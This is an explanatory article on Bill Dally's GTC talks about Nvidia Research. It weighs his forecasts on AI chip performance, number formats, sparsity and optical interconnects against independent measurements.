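# Bill Dally's GTC talks on Nvidia Research and the future of AI hardware

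## What are Bill Dally's GTC talks, and what does Nvidia Research do?

Bill Dally, an American computer scientist, has been chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia since 2009 and heads its research laboratory, Nvidia Research. He speaks regularly at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, which is held every spring in California and also has editions in other countries. His talks cover the laboratory's work and how he expects hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) to develop. More than 8,000 people attended GTC in 2018, according to Computer Graphics World's *NVIDIA Makes News Splash at GTC 2018* (2018), and NVIDIA (2026) counted 1,000 sessions and 2,000 speakers for the 2026 conference. Jensen Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, gives the main keynote.

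Nvidia's central product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. It began as a way to speed up graphics in games, and Nvidia then found other uses for it, as Kerravala recounts in *GTC 2022* (2022). It suits AI because a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time. Training sets the network's internal numbers from data, and inference is running the finished model. A language model handles text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, so engineers measure inference speed in tokens per second.

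Dally refers often to Moore's law, the observation, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades the cost of each transistor also fell, so each new generation of chips brought more computing for the same money. In *GTC Silicon Valley-2019* (2019), Dally wrote that better manufacturing contributes little to performance. In Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia shows new research on using AI to improve chip designs* (2023), he said that a transistor now costs more in a new process than in the old one, and that gains have to come from cleverer design. He prefers to measure progress by Huang's law, the claim that GPU performance on AI at least doubles every year.

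Dally came to Nvidia after more than two decades of building parallel computers, machines in which many processors share one job. His official biography, NVIDIA's *William Dally*, outlines this work. At the California Institute of Technology, between 1983 and 1986, he designed a chip that pioneered wormhole routing, in which a message crosses a network of processors as a chain of small pieces and the first piece moves on before the last has arrived. He worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1986 to 1997, where his team built two experimental parallel computers, the J-Machine and the M-Machine. He then spent 12 years at Stanford University, where he chaired the computer science department and developed stream processing, in which long runs of data pass through small programs that treat every item alike. According to a tribute, SVEC's *Dr. William J. Dally 2023* (2023), this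 work led to GPU computing, though tributes tend to be generous about influence. At GTC, he still talks about the problems he worked on at universities, especially how to move data between processors quickly.

### The talks since 2018

The earliest of Dally's GTC talks with usable records is a 2018 keynote in Israel. He had been Nvidia's chief scientist for nine years by then and had probably spoken at GTC before.

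| Date | Event | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GTC Israel | Keynote on accelerated computing for machine learning |
| March 2019 | GTC, San Jose | 20-minute briefing for reporters on Nvidia Research; a separate talk, "Accelerating AI" |
| December 2020 | GTC China, online | Keynote on Nvidia's hardware and three research projects |
| 2021 | GTC | Talk on the laboratory's AI research |
| 2022 | GTC | Overview of the laboratory, mostly on AI tools for chip design |
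| 2023 | GTC, online | Overview, "Insights from NVIDIA Research" |
| 2024 | GTC, San Jose | Conversation with Fei-Fei Li, computer scientist at Stanford |
| March 2025 | GTC, San Jose | Conversation with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta |
| March 2026 | GTC, San Jose | Conversation with Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google |

Two of these talks are barely documented, so any predictions Dally made in them are unavailable. The 2021 talk gets one sentence in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU powered AI improves GPU designs*, an article about the 2022 talk, which says that Dally stressed the importance of AI and described five Nvidia labs working on it. Puget Systems' *GTC23 Notes And Selected Sessions* (2023) gives the title of the 2023 talk and warmly recommends it, but doesn't describe its contents.

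Up to 2023, Dally mostly reported on his own laboratory. HPCwire's *Nvidia R&D chief on how AI is improving chip design* (2022) called this look inside the lab a regular feature of the spring conference. Since 2024, his best-documented appearances have been conversations with well-known scientists from outside the company, though research news still comes up. In 2026, he questioned Dean about AI models that might train their own successors and, between questions, described Nvidia's experiments with faster routers and stacked memory (Computer Weekly, *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, 2026). In the overviews, Dally chose the projects and showed slides with figures, whereas in the conversations he gives his own forecasts as comments on someone else's subject. Nvidia published its 2025 overview of the laboratory in a company post instead, *Innovation to Impact*.

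He also takes part in a smaller GTC event where doctoral students with Nvidia fellowships present their work. *GTC Silicon Valley-2019* (Agrawal, Badki and colleagues, 2019) lists him for that year, and NVIDIA's *Researchers/Educators (GTC 2025)* (2025) lists him alongside ten students.

All of this needs to be read with some care, because Dally speaks for a company that sells the hardware he discusses. HPCwire called his 2022 talk "a neat reverse sales pitch" because it was about how Nvidia uses its own products to design more of them. After a first visit, Lockwood (2025) wrote in *GTC 2025 recap* that the organisers had built the programme to feed attendees Nvidia's messages, and that most technical sessions drew their themes from Huang's keynote.

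The record is also unusually second-hand. Nvidia declined to share the slides from the 2019 briefing, so AIwire's *GTC 2019* (2019) used photographs taken on a phone. The fullest free account of the 2020 keynote is a post on Nvidia's own blog, Merritt's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*. The transcript, *NVIDIA Corp GTC China 2020 Keynote Transcript* (Dally, 2020), requires a login after a few paragraphs. For the later conversations, there are machine-made transcripts and summaries, such as Conference Intel's *Frontiers of AI and Computing* (2025) on the session with LeCun. Small errors appear even where a human editor could have caught them. The biography in insideHPC's *Bill Dally Keynote on Accelerated Machine Learning from GTC Israel* calls the J-Machine and M-Machine the "K-Machine" and the "N-Machine", and misspells Caltech as "CatTech".

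Slides from other venues fill some of the gaps, including Dally (2022), *Deep Learning Hardware*, for a computing society in Orange County, and Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*, for the chip conference Hot Chips. Research papers also help, because readers can check figures against them. In the 2020 keynote, Dally announced an experimental inference chip that could do 100 trillion operations per second for each watt of power. AIwire's *Nvidia Probes Accelerators, Photons, GPU Scaling* (2020) made clear that this number came from a simulation. Two years later, Dally and his colleagues published a design in a current manufacturing process that reached 95.6 trillion, according to the title of their paper. The simulated figure was therefore about right for a research design, but this doesn't mean that customers could buy such a chip.

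### How the laboratory works

Nvidia founded the laboratory in 2006, and its first researcher was David Luebke, who now leads its graphics research. Dally says that in 2008 Huang persuaded him to leave academia and start Nvidia Research "in its current incarnation". NVIDIA's *Research Labs* gives both accounts some official support by naming Huang, Dally and David Kirk as the founders.

At the 2019 briefing, which AIwire printed largely in his own words, Dally said he had looked at the research laboratories of many other companies. Most either did great research or had a large effect on their company, but hardly any did both. Those in the first group published plenty of papers but lost touch with the people who made the products, while those in the second became consultants to the product groups and did mostly development work. He wanted Nvidia's laboratory to do both, and six years later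 he still described the job the same way: "It's easy to do one or the other. It's hard to do both."

Two habits are supposed to keep it on that line. First, Dally weighs a project's potential benefit against the effort needed to test it, and looks for experiments that take very little effort but would matter a great deal if they worked. Nvidia says that researchers at other companies see themselves as working further ahead in time than the product teams, while its own researchers are meant to take bigger risks, whatever the timescale. The second habit is to involve the product groups from the start of a project. Dally said that engineers who have watched a technology develop feel that it is partly theirs and adopt it more readily. More important, in his view, they keep the researchers working on problems that products really have rather than ones academics imagine.

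Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said in the 2025 post that the team often finds that its great ideas from the laboratory do not work in the real world. This suggests that early contact with product groups filters out some impractical ideas, as Dally wants. Publishing is secondary, "a really important side effect" in Luebke's words, though the laboratory publishes a great deal and releases much of its software openly.

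It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the method works. A laboratory that deliberately takes large risks should have many failed projects, and its failure rate would be better evidence about Dally's approach than any list of successes. Dally's 2019 slide listed successes, and the 2025 post names no failed projects.

The laboratory has grown steadily but is still small for a company of Nvidia's size. It had roughly 175 full-time researchers in 2019 and 200 at the end of 2020, according to Merritt. Tom's Hardware put the number at about 300 in 2022. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on Dally's Hot Chips talk, gives it as more than 300, and by March 2025 Nvidia put it at around 400. The laboratory's first project was in graphics, and it now has teams for chip design, networking, programming systems, language models, climate science, humanoid robots and self-driving cars.

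### Three projects that became products

Dally likes to cite three projects as proof that the laboratory's ideas reach customers, and the oldest is ray tracing. Games traditionally draw a scene by projecting its shapes onto the screen and colouring them with approximations of light and shadow. Ray tracing calculates the light instead. For each point in the picture, the computer sends a line from the viewer's eye into the scene, finds the first surface it meets, and then follows further lines towards the light sources and whatever that surface reflects. *GTC18* (Moore, 2018) describes the result as much more realistic. The method requires an enormous number of geometric tests for every picture, and a game has to draw dozens of pictures a second.

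Nvidia's researchers began working on ray tracing soon after the laboratory opened in 2006, developing both algorithms and hardware. In 2009, a team under Steven Parker released the first product, OptiX, a software framework for ray tracing on GPUs. In 2018, the company launched RTX, a line of graphics chips with special circuits, called RT Cores, that made ray tracing fast enough for games.

The second project, a software library called cuDNN, went much faster. It contains GPU routines for common neural network operations, which researchers can call instead of writing low-level code for each chip. Dally told Merritt that in 2011 he assigned Catanzaro to work with Andrew Ng, then a professor at Stanford, on the project that became cuDNN. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was still a niche field. Nvidia released the library in 2014, and Dally credits it with starting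 much of the company's work in deep learning.

The third, NVLink, is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and NVSwitch is the chip that joins many of these connections so that every GPU in a group can reach every other. Both go back to a research proposal that Dally submitted to the US Department of Energy in 2012. The laboratory built the first prototypes but, as Dally tells it, the product teams "grabbed the work out of our hands before we were ready". Huang presented NVSwitch at GTC in 2018 as a way to connect up to 16 GPUs. Nvidia had little standing in networking before this. Connections between chips have since become one of Dally's main subjects, including the optical links he described to reporters in 2019 (De Maesschalck, 2019, *Nothing about a 7nm GPU at NVIDIA GTC*).

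The launch dates are public record, but only Nvidia's own people have said how much credit the laboratory deserves, and they have an interest in the answer. Luebke said in 2025 that the most transformative thing Nvidia ever developed was CUDA, which came before the company had a formal research group. CUDA is the 2006 software platform that lets programmers use a GPU for work other than graphics. Nvidia had hired top researchers and put them to work with its chip architects. That fits Dally's argument for early contact with product groups, but it also means that Nvidia could develop something like CUDA without a laboratory.

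The three histories help in judging Dally's forecasts. cuDNN took about three years to go from the start of research to a mass-market product, and ray tracing took about twelve. A prototype that Dally shows at GTC has therefore not necessarily failed if it is not on sale five years later.

### A forecast about graphics

In the 2020 keynote, Dally made a prediction that has now had time to come true. He said that Nvidia's chips were only a few generations away from using path tracing to draw "amazing images" fast enough for games, and that the company would also be able to "generate whole scenes with AI". Path tracing is a more thorough form of ray tracing. For each point in the picture, the computer follows many randomly chosen paths of light through successive bounces and averages the results. Using too few paths makes the picture grainy, which is why film studios could use the method long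 before games could. To illustrate scene generation, Dally showed GauGAN, a program from his laboratory, painting a realistic landscape from a user's spoken description.

The first half has held up. Nvidia brought out a path-traced version of the puzzle game *Portal* in December 2022, only one generation of graphics chips after the keynote. At GTC 2026 Huang introduced DLSS 5, which according to NVIDIA gives photorealistic pictures at 4K resolution, in real time, on a user's own machine. ("Photorealistic" is the company's word, from a launch video.)

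DLSS has brought AI into making the images, whereas Dally had spoken of path tracing for the images and AI for the scenes. The original version, which came out of Nvidia Research and went on sale with RTX in 2018, has the graphics chip calculate only a fraction of the points in a picture and a neural network fill in the rest. Nvidia calls the 2026 version "3D-guided neural rendering", which suggests that the game still supplies the shapes and their positions while the network determines more of how they look.

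The second half of the prediction has come true mainly outside games. Cosmos, which also came from the laboratory, generates scenes of the physical world, and Nvidia offers it to developers of robots and self-driving cars. On a stronger reading, Dally was predicting games in which a neural network generates the whole world without a 3D model to guide it. DLSS 5 does not do this.

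## Why have Nvidia's chips become thousands of times faster at AI, and can that continue?

Dally answers the first half of this question with a chart he has been updating since at least 2022. It plots the most arithmetic a single Nvidia chip can do when running a neural network, in trillions of operations per second, starting in 2012 with a chip that managed 3.94. In his March 2022 slides, the chart ended at 1,248, a gain of 317 times in 8 years. At Hot Chips in 2023, it reached 4,000, or about 1,000 times in 10 years. The current version ends at 20,000 with the B200, a chip from Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell generation, a gain Dally rounds to 5,000 times in 12 years. He showed it to a workshop on the electricity use of data centres in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), and again in Singapore in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

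All three versions work out to a doubling every year, give or take 3%, which is the pace of Huang's law, named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In his GTC China keynote in December 2020, Dally said he expected the law to continue "for the foreseeable future", as Merritt reported. Nvidia's best chip at the time was the A100, shown on the chart at 1,248. The B200 came four years later and is 16 times higher on the chart, which equals four doublings.

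By the chart's figures, the forecast held at least until 2024, though the comparison is generous. The axis is labelled "Int 8 TOPS", meaning trillions of operations on 8-bit whole numbers, but the 2012 chip worked on 32-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit ones. From the A100 onwards, the figures also assume that half of the network's weights (its internal numbers) are zero and that the chip can skip them. Without that assumption, the A100's figure drops from 1,248 to 624. All the figures are theoretical peaks.

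The Singapore transcript needs checking against the slides. It lists the second chip on the chart at "about six petaflops", but the slides list it at 6.84 teraflops, roughly a thousandth of that. It also dates Nvidia's first 16-bit arithmetic to about 2015, one chip generation earlier than the 2022 slides do.

### Where the 5,000 comes from

Dally splits the gain into factors that multiply together. In Singapore he gave a number for every factor except complex instructions. Dividing the total gain of 5,000 by the other factors leaves about 13 for complex instructions, close to the 12.5 in his 2024 slides.

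| Source of the gain | 2012–2022 | 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The two columns differ by the step from the 2022 chip, the H100, to the B200. Nearly all of that improvement came from halving the number format from 8 bits to 4 and putting two dies in one package. A die is the piece of silicon that normally makes up a whole chip, and both of these are as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Complex instructions and sparsity added nothing new. Dally told the Singapore audience that Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" with the second die and that the gain was "really 2,500".

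Dally attributes little of the speedup to manufacturing. Nvidia went from a "28-nanometre" process to a "4-nanometre" one, but he says these numbers, which differ by a factor of seven, are partly made up. The spacing of the metal wires on the chip, which he thinks matters more, shrank by a factor of slightly less than three. One of his 2022 slides reads "But Moore's Law is Dead", and a year later he commented on the rising cost of transistors to Reuters, in a story carried by Cyprus Mail.

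The factor of 3 depends on how Dally measures, and it is probably low. He credits manufacturing only with the improvement in performance per watt, but smaller transistors also leave room for more arithmetic units on each die. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), a short analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, lists rising transistor counts first among the causes of faster AI chips.

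### Complex instructions

Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that these steps use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a GPU, while the arithmetic itself, one multiplication and one addition on 16-bit numbers, uses only 1.5. He converts his figures for GPU instructions to an old 45-nanometre process so that he can compare chips of different ages. Ordinary processors are far less efficient. One Arm processor on his slides, with figures for a 28-nanometre process, uses 250 picojoules to carry out an addition that itself needs 0.032.

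The remedy is to have each instruction do more. In 2016 Nvidia added an instruction that does four multiply-adds at once. In 2017 it added one that multiplies two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An 8-bit version followed in 2018. Nvidia calls the circuits that run these matrix instructions tensor cores, a name Dally attributes to the marketing department.

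| One instruction does | Energy for the arithmetic | Overhead, as Dally gives it | Overhead as a share of all energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds | 6 pJ | 500% | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 22% | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 16% | 16% |

Dally seems to have calculated his percentages in two ways. The first two are the 30 picojoules of overhead divided by the energy of the arithmetic alone, and the last two are the overhead divided by the energy of the arithmetic and overhead together. The first method would give 27% and 19% for the matrix instructions. The last column uses the second method for all four instructions.

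Sixty-four separate multiply-adds would use about 2,000 picojoules, while one matrix instruction does the same work with 140. That is 14 times less energy, close to the factor of 12.5 in Dally's breakdown. Cutting overhead further would gain little. He puts it at about 11% in today's GPUs, so removing all of it would make them only about 12% more efficient.

### Numbers with four bits

The 2012 chip used 32-bit numbers because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. Neural networks can work with much less precision, and using fewer bits saves a lot of energy because a multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy to about a quarter. The figures on Dally's slides match this, with 3.1 picojoules for multiplying 32-bit whole numbers and 0.2 for 8-bit ones.

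In Singapore, Dally said that going from 32 bits to 16 and from 16 to 8 each gave a factor of 4, and that going from 8 to 4 gave "almost 4x". Those factors multiply to nearly 64, but his total was 32, which leaves only a factor of 2 for the last step. That fits the B200's specifications, which list 10,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 20,000 trillion at 4.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so software uses a scale factor to stretch those values over the range of numbers in the network. Engineers used to compute one scale factor for an entire layer, so a few large numbers made the steps between values coarse for all the others. NVFP4, the 4-bit format that Nvidia introduced with Blackwell, has a separate scale factor for every 16 numbers. Each scale factor takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. Dally estimates that this finer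 scaling, which his laboratory published in 2021, adds the equivalent of about one bit of precision.

He gets almost two more from choosing the range well. Suppose the numbers in a layer run from −0.8 to 0.8 but nearly all of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Spreading 16 values over the full range leaves gaps of about 0.1. If the software instead treats everything beyond 0.2 as 0.2 ("clipping"), the gaps shrink to about 0.025, as they would with two more bits. A few outliers come out badly wrong and everything else becomes more accurate. Dally's slides express the trade-off as an average squared error, J, that depends on the clipping limit s:

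$$J(s) = \frac{4^{-B}}{3}\,s^2\int_0^s f(x)\,dx + \int_s^\infty (s-x)^2 f(x)\,dx$$

Here B is the number of bits and f(x) describes how common numbers of size x are. The first term is the rounding error of the numbers inside the limit, which grows as the limit rises because the 16 values are spread over a wider range. The second is the error from clipping the numbers outside the limit. The best limit is the point where lowering it slightly would add as much clipping error as it removes in rounding error. Dally described it loosely as the point where the two errors are equal.

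Software can work out the limit for the network's weights in advance. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next change with every input, so Dally uses a quick approximation for them that gets close enough after a couple of iterations. On the typical layers he showed, clipping made 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

The next format on his list, already there in 2022, is logarithmic. A logarithmic number stores only a sign and an exponent, and the exponent can be a fraction. If the exponents go up in quarters, each value is about 19% larger than the one before, so rounding is never off by more than about 9%. Floating point, the usual kind of format, stores an exponent and a few further digits. Rounding can be off by up to 13% in a comparable floating-point format and up to 33% with 4-bit whole numbers.

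Multiplication becomes very simple, because the chip only has to add the exponents, as people once did with slide rules. Addition is harder, because the chip must convert to ordinary numbers, add them and convert back. But a neural network adds up thousands of products at a time, so the chip can share conversions among them. In the method described in a patent application that Dally cites, the chip sorts the products into a few bins by the fractional part of the exponent, adds up each bin with ordinary arithmetic, and does the difficult conversion once per bin at the end.

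Dally admits that logarithmic numbers have had little commercial success because floating-point numbers are almost as good. Reducing the error from 13% to 9% is worth about half a bit. Efficient multiplication was also a bigger advantage at 16 bits than at 4, where multiplication takes few resources anyway.

### Skipping the zeros

Sparsity was hard to build into hardware. In 2015, Dally and his co-author Song Han showed that they could set most of a neural network's weights to zero without losing accuracy. A chip could then skip the multiplications by zero. But the zeros fall in irregular places, and hardware works best when numbers arrive in a fixed order. Dally spent the next four or five years looking for a practical design and says he published many ideas that turned out to be bad.

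One of these was SCNN, a 2017 design that multiplied all the non-zero inputs by all the non-zero weights and sorted out the results afterwards. He now calls this "almost exactly the wrong way of doing it". Multiplying two 4-bit numbers gives an 8-bit result, so the chip was sorting its bulkiest data. According to his 2022 slides, SCNN and an earlier design called EIE brought only marginal gains once he counted the whole system.

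The A100 successfully took advantage of zeros by restricting where they can be. At least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Developers train the network normally, then set the smallest weights to zero to fit the pattern and train it again so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores only the remaining weights and a record of their positions. It uses the record to select the matching inputs, then does a regular multiplication of half the size.

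Dally counts this as a doubling for every GPU since 2020, but developers benefit only if they prune and retrain the network. In 2022 he thought "much more" was possible by also using zeros in the inputs and keeping only 25% or even 10% of the numbers.

### From MAGNet to Blackwell

Dally's laboratory tries out such ideas on small experimental accelerators, chips that do only one kind of job. MAGNet generates designs for these chips so that researchers can compare many arrangements of the same parts. Much of the comparison is about which data should stay next to the arithmetic units and which should move, because moving data uses energy. Better arrangements improved energy efficiency by 43% on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network.

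The simulated chip from the 2020 keynote, which reached 100 trillion operations per second per watt, was a MAGNet design. So was the later physical test chip, which reached 95.6 trillion using 4-bit numbers with a separate scale factor for each small group of them. An earlier test chip, Simba, reached about 9 trillion.

The prototype's figure of 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt applies under favourable conditions, at 0.46 volts, the lowest voltage in the chip's range, and with half of the input numbers equal to zero. The chip measures 0.153 square millimetres and does about 0.3 trillion operations per second at its slowest clock speed, which presumably goes with the lowest voltage. The A100 does 6.24 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, but some of its power goes to a large memory and fast links to other chips. In Singapore, Dally still quoted about 100 trillion for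 the prototype, as he had in 2020.

The test chip mattered more as a way to try out features for later GPUs. Dally said in a 2022 slide that whatever works in an accelerator "will ultimately become part of the GPU". The small-group scale factors did so two years later in Blackwell, where they make NVFP4 usable.

### Can the doubling continue?

Several of the gains in Dally's breakdown cannot happen again. Number formats can be halved only twice more before they reach a single bit. A third or fourth die would add speed, but each would also add to the chip's cost and power use. Without the factors for number formats, sparsity and the second die, the 5,000-fold gain falls to about 39-fold, which is 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Complex instructions account for a factor of 13 within that 39, and there is little room to improve them further. Manufacturing accounts for the other factor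 of 3, which over 12 years is less than 10% a year.

Outside researchers also find that performance falls well short of doubling each year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined 102 Nvidia chips and found that 16-bit performance grew by 62% a year, or 69% for each year's best chip. They criticise Huang's law for comparing different number formats and call it implausible that formats can keep shrinking. Rahman's figure for growth in 16-bit performance is only 36% a year. It matches the remainder from Dally's chart partly by luck, because Rahman covers many manufacturers and leaves out tensor cores, which Dally's remainder includes.

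Dally's figures for the chips are largely consistent with those of Del Sozzo and colleagues. The 16-bit series in their study uses 32-bit figures for the older models, so it still includes one change of format. Dally's chart would rise by about 71% a year if it also kept that change but left out sparsity and the two later halvings of bit width. Dally and the researchers disagree about what to count as progress. Dally could argue that a customer running a 4-bit model gets the 4-bit speed. That seems a fair way to measure past progress, but the 16-bit figure is a better guide to the future.

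Energy efficiency has also improved, by 1,250 times in 12 years, or 81% a year, according to Dally's 2024 slides. That implies a chip now draws about four times as much power as in 2012. Rahman (2024) found about half that rate of improvement in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format used, so that switching to a smaller format alone wouldn't count as an improvement. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as customers switched to Blackwell.

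A chip's AI performance depends on memory and communication between chips as well as peak arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduced an index that accounts for all three. On that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but the gap suggests that hardware is improving in ways that Dally's chart leaves out.

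In Singapore, an audience member told Dally that the computation needed to train the largest models had grown 10 million times in about a decade, partly because developers used far more GPUs. The questioner doubted that number formats could support another decade of such growth. Dally agreed that the easy steps were gone but saw "still room for a bunch of doublings". He said that formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits" but declined to give details because they concern upcoming GPUs.

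He also mentioned arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives common values such short codes that the average can fall below one bit per value. This would save memory and traffic, but the chip has to unpack the values before it can multiply them, and Dally wrote in his 2022 slides that coding "makes math expensive". Arithmetic took 47% of the energy in a research accelerator that he analysed at Hot Chips. Even if arithmetic had used no energy, the accelerator's efficiency would not quite have doubled, although shorter numbers also take less energy to move.

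In his reply, Dally implicitly retreated to a much slower pace than Huang's law. He said Nvidia would get there "if we can keep doubling our performance every GPU generation". The Ampere (A100), Hopper (H100) and Blackwell (B200) generations appeared in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year, which is much closer to the independent measurements.

In his 2024 slides, Dally had already forecast a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, without giving a date. At a doubling a year, those gains would run out in a little over three years. He expected a larger gain, between 10 and 100 times, from the models themselves if developers make them more efficient and more specialised. In Singapore he gave the old example of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that beat its rival VGG with about a tenth of the operations.

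## How does Dally expect thousands of chips to work together?

Faster chips account for only part of the growth in AI computing. In his talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* in Singapore, Dally showed that the arithmetic needed to train a leading model grew by a factor of 10 million between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and a GPT model from about 2024. He estimated that the newest models need about ten times more again. By his count, a single Nvidia GPU became 5,000 times faster over the same period, and he said the remaining factor of 2,000 came from running many GPUs in parallel.

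This division is rough. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for about two weeks, so a factor of 2,000 would mean 4,000 GPUs working for the same two weeks. The real factor is probably larger, because the 5,000-fold speedup per chip is based on the B200's peak speed at inference and overstates the gain in training. The B200 also reached its first customers only in 2024, so that year's models mostly trained on older chips. The previous generation was about 1,000 times faster than the 2012 chip, which would leave a factor of 10,000 to come from more GPUs and longer training.

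### Splitting the work

The easiest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism, in which each GPU trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. After every batch of examples, the GPUs exchange their changes to the weights, so every copy learns from all the data. Dally said this allows "some amount of scaling", but to go further developers have to divide the model itself.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Four GPUs might each store a quarter of a matrix, do the multiplications for that quarter and combine their results. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers of the model, and each passes its results to the next. A large training run uses all of these methods at once, across thousands of GPUs. Running a trained language model typically takes tens of GPUs, because the model doesn't fit on one.

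GPUs that share a matrix exchange results many times during each pass through the model, so they need very fast connections. Copies of the whole model exchange data only once per batch, so they can be further apart. Nvidia therefore builds two kinds of network. The scale-up network, NVLink, joins a group of GPUs so tightly that they act almost as one machine. The scale-out network joins many such groups over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Dally said the scale-out network can connect tens of thousands of GPUs, and in some cases hundreds of thousands.

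Much of the traffic on both networks consists of numbers that the GPUs need to add up. Suppose 72 GPUs each hold a long list of numbers and all of them need the sum of those lists. Without help from the network, each GPU handles one part of the list. It collects that part from the other 71, adds the numbers up and sends the result back to them. Each GPU therefore sends nearly two lists' worth of data. Nvidia's switches can do the additions instead, so each GPU sends its list once and gets the sum back. Dally says this halves the communication.

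Programmers also have to decide which GPU does what, and in his 2020 GTC China keynote Dally presented Legate, software that does this for them. It takes a program written for one GPU and runs it on a system of any size, from the Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and hobby projects, to a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs. According to AIwire, programmers only have to change their Python code to load Legate, which automates the other steps. Underneath Legate, a system called Legion manages the program while it runs. Dally said that Legate kept the GPUs busier than another task scheduler did, but this was Nvidia's own comparison. Merritt reported that US national laboratories were already trying Legate.

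Automatic tools have to compete with careful tuning, which can make a large difference. In Singapore, Dally said six months of software work sped up the H100 by a factor of 2.5 to 3 on MLPerf, an independent set of AI speed tests, with no change to the hardware.

### From copper to light

NVLink sends electrical signals through copper. Signals fade along a wire, and faster signals fade sooner, so each increase in speed shortens the distance a cable can cover. At GTC in March 2019, Dally predicted that copper would start to reach its limits as speeds approached 100 gigabits per second, De Maesschalck reported. Dally's laboratory was working on optical links to replace copper. The target, according to AIwire, was to send 2 terabits per second for every millimetre of chip edge, using 2 picojoules per bit.

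The technique is called dense wavelength division multiplexing, and telecom companies have used it in their networks for decades. A light source produces many colours, and for each colour, a tiny ring on the chip encodes a stream of data in the light. All the colours travel down the same fibre, and rings at the other end separate them. The 2019 design had 32 colours carrying 12.5 gigabits per second each, or 400 gigabits per second per fibre, and Dally planned to double the number of colours in the next version.

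In the 2020 keynote, Dally said Nvidia saw a way of doubling NVLink's speed and "maybe doubling it again", after which electrical signals would reach their limit. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GTC China 2020 Co-Packaged Photonics and Inference*, his slides showed existing electrical links reaching 0.3 metres and using 8 picojoules per bit. The optical replacement would use 4 picojoules per bit and reach between 20 and 100 metres, according to TechPowerUp (2020). That energy target was double the 2019 one, although the two figures may not cover the same parts of the link. Dally also showed a mock-up of a machine with more than 160 optically linked GPUs.

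Dally presented a fuller design in March 2022 at the Optical Fiber Communication conference. It put the optics in the same package as the chip, an arrangement called co-packaged optics. The lasers sat outside the package, where technicians could replace them. Each GPU had two optical units with 24 fibres each, and each unit carried 4.8 terabits per second at 3.5 picojoules per bit. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Shows What Optically Linked GPU Systems Might Look Like* points out that longer links would let engineers spread the GPUs out, which would make them easier to cool.

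At NVLink speeds, a few picojoules per bit amount to a lot of power. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of GPUs, can move 28.8 terabits per second over NVLink, counting both directions. At 8 picojoules per bit, the figure in the 2020 slides, one GPU's links would use 230 watts at full speed, compared with about 100 watts at 3.5 picojoules per bit.

Copper has lasted longer than Dally expected in 2019. Nvidia's NVL72 cabinet connects 72 Blackwell GPUs with electrical cables at 200 gigabits per second, twice the speed at which he had expected trouble. He told the Singapore audience that this works because Nvidia packs the GPUs very close together and keeps the cables short.

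| GPU | Year | NVLink speed per GPU, both directions | GPUs in one NVLink group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 600 GB/s | 8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 900 GB/s | 8, or up to 256 with extra switches |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,800 GB/s | 72 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3,600 GB/s | 72 |

The 2020 forecast was more accurate. Rubin's NVLink is six times as fast as the A100's, or slightly more than two and a half doublings. The speed of a single electrical lane doubled twice, from 50 gigabits per second on the A100 to 200 on the B200. Rubin then gained another factor of two by sending data both ways over the same wires. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) write in *Nvidia*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia has been unable to double the lane speed again. Dally had predicted something very close to this pattern of two doublings followed by serious difficulty.

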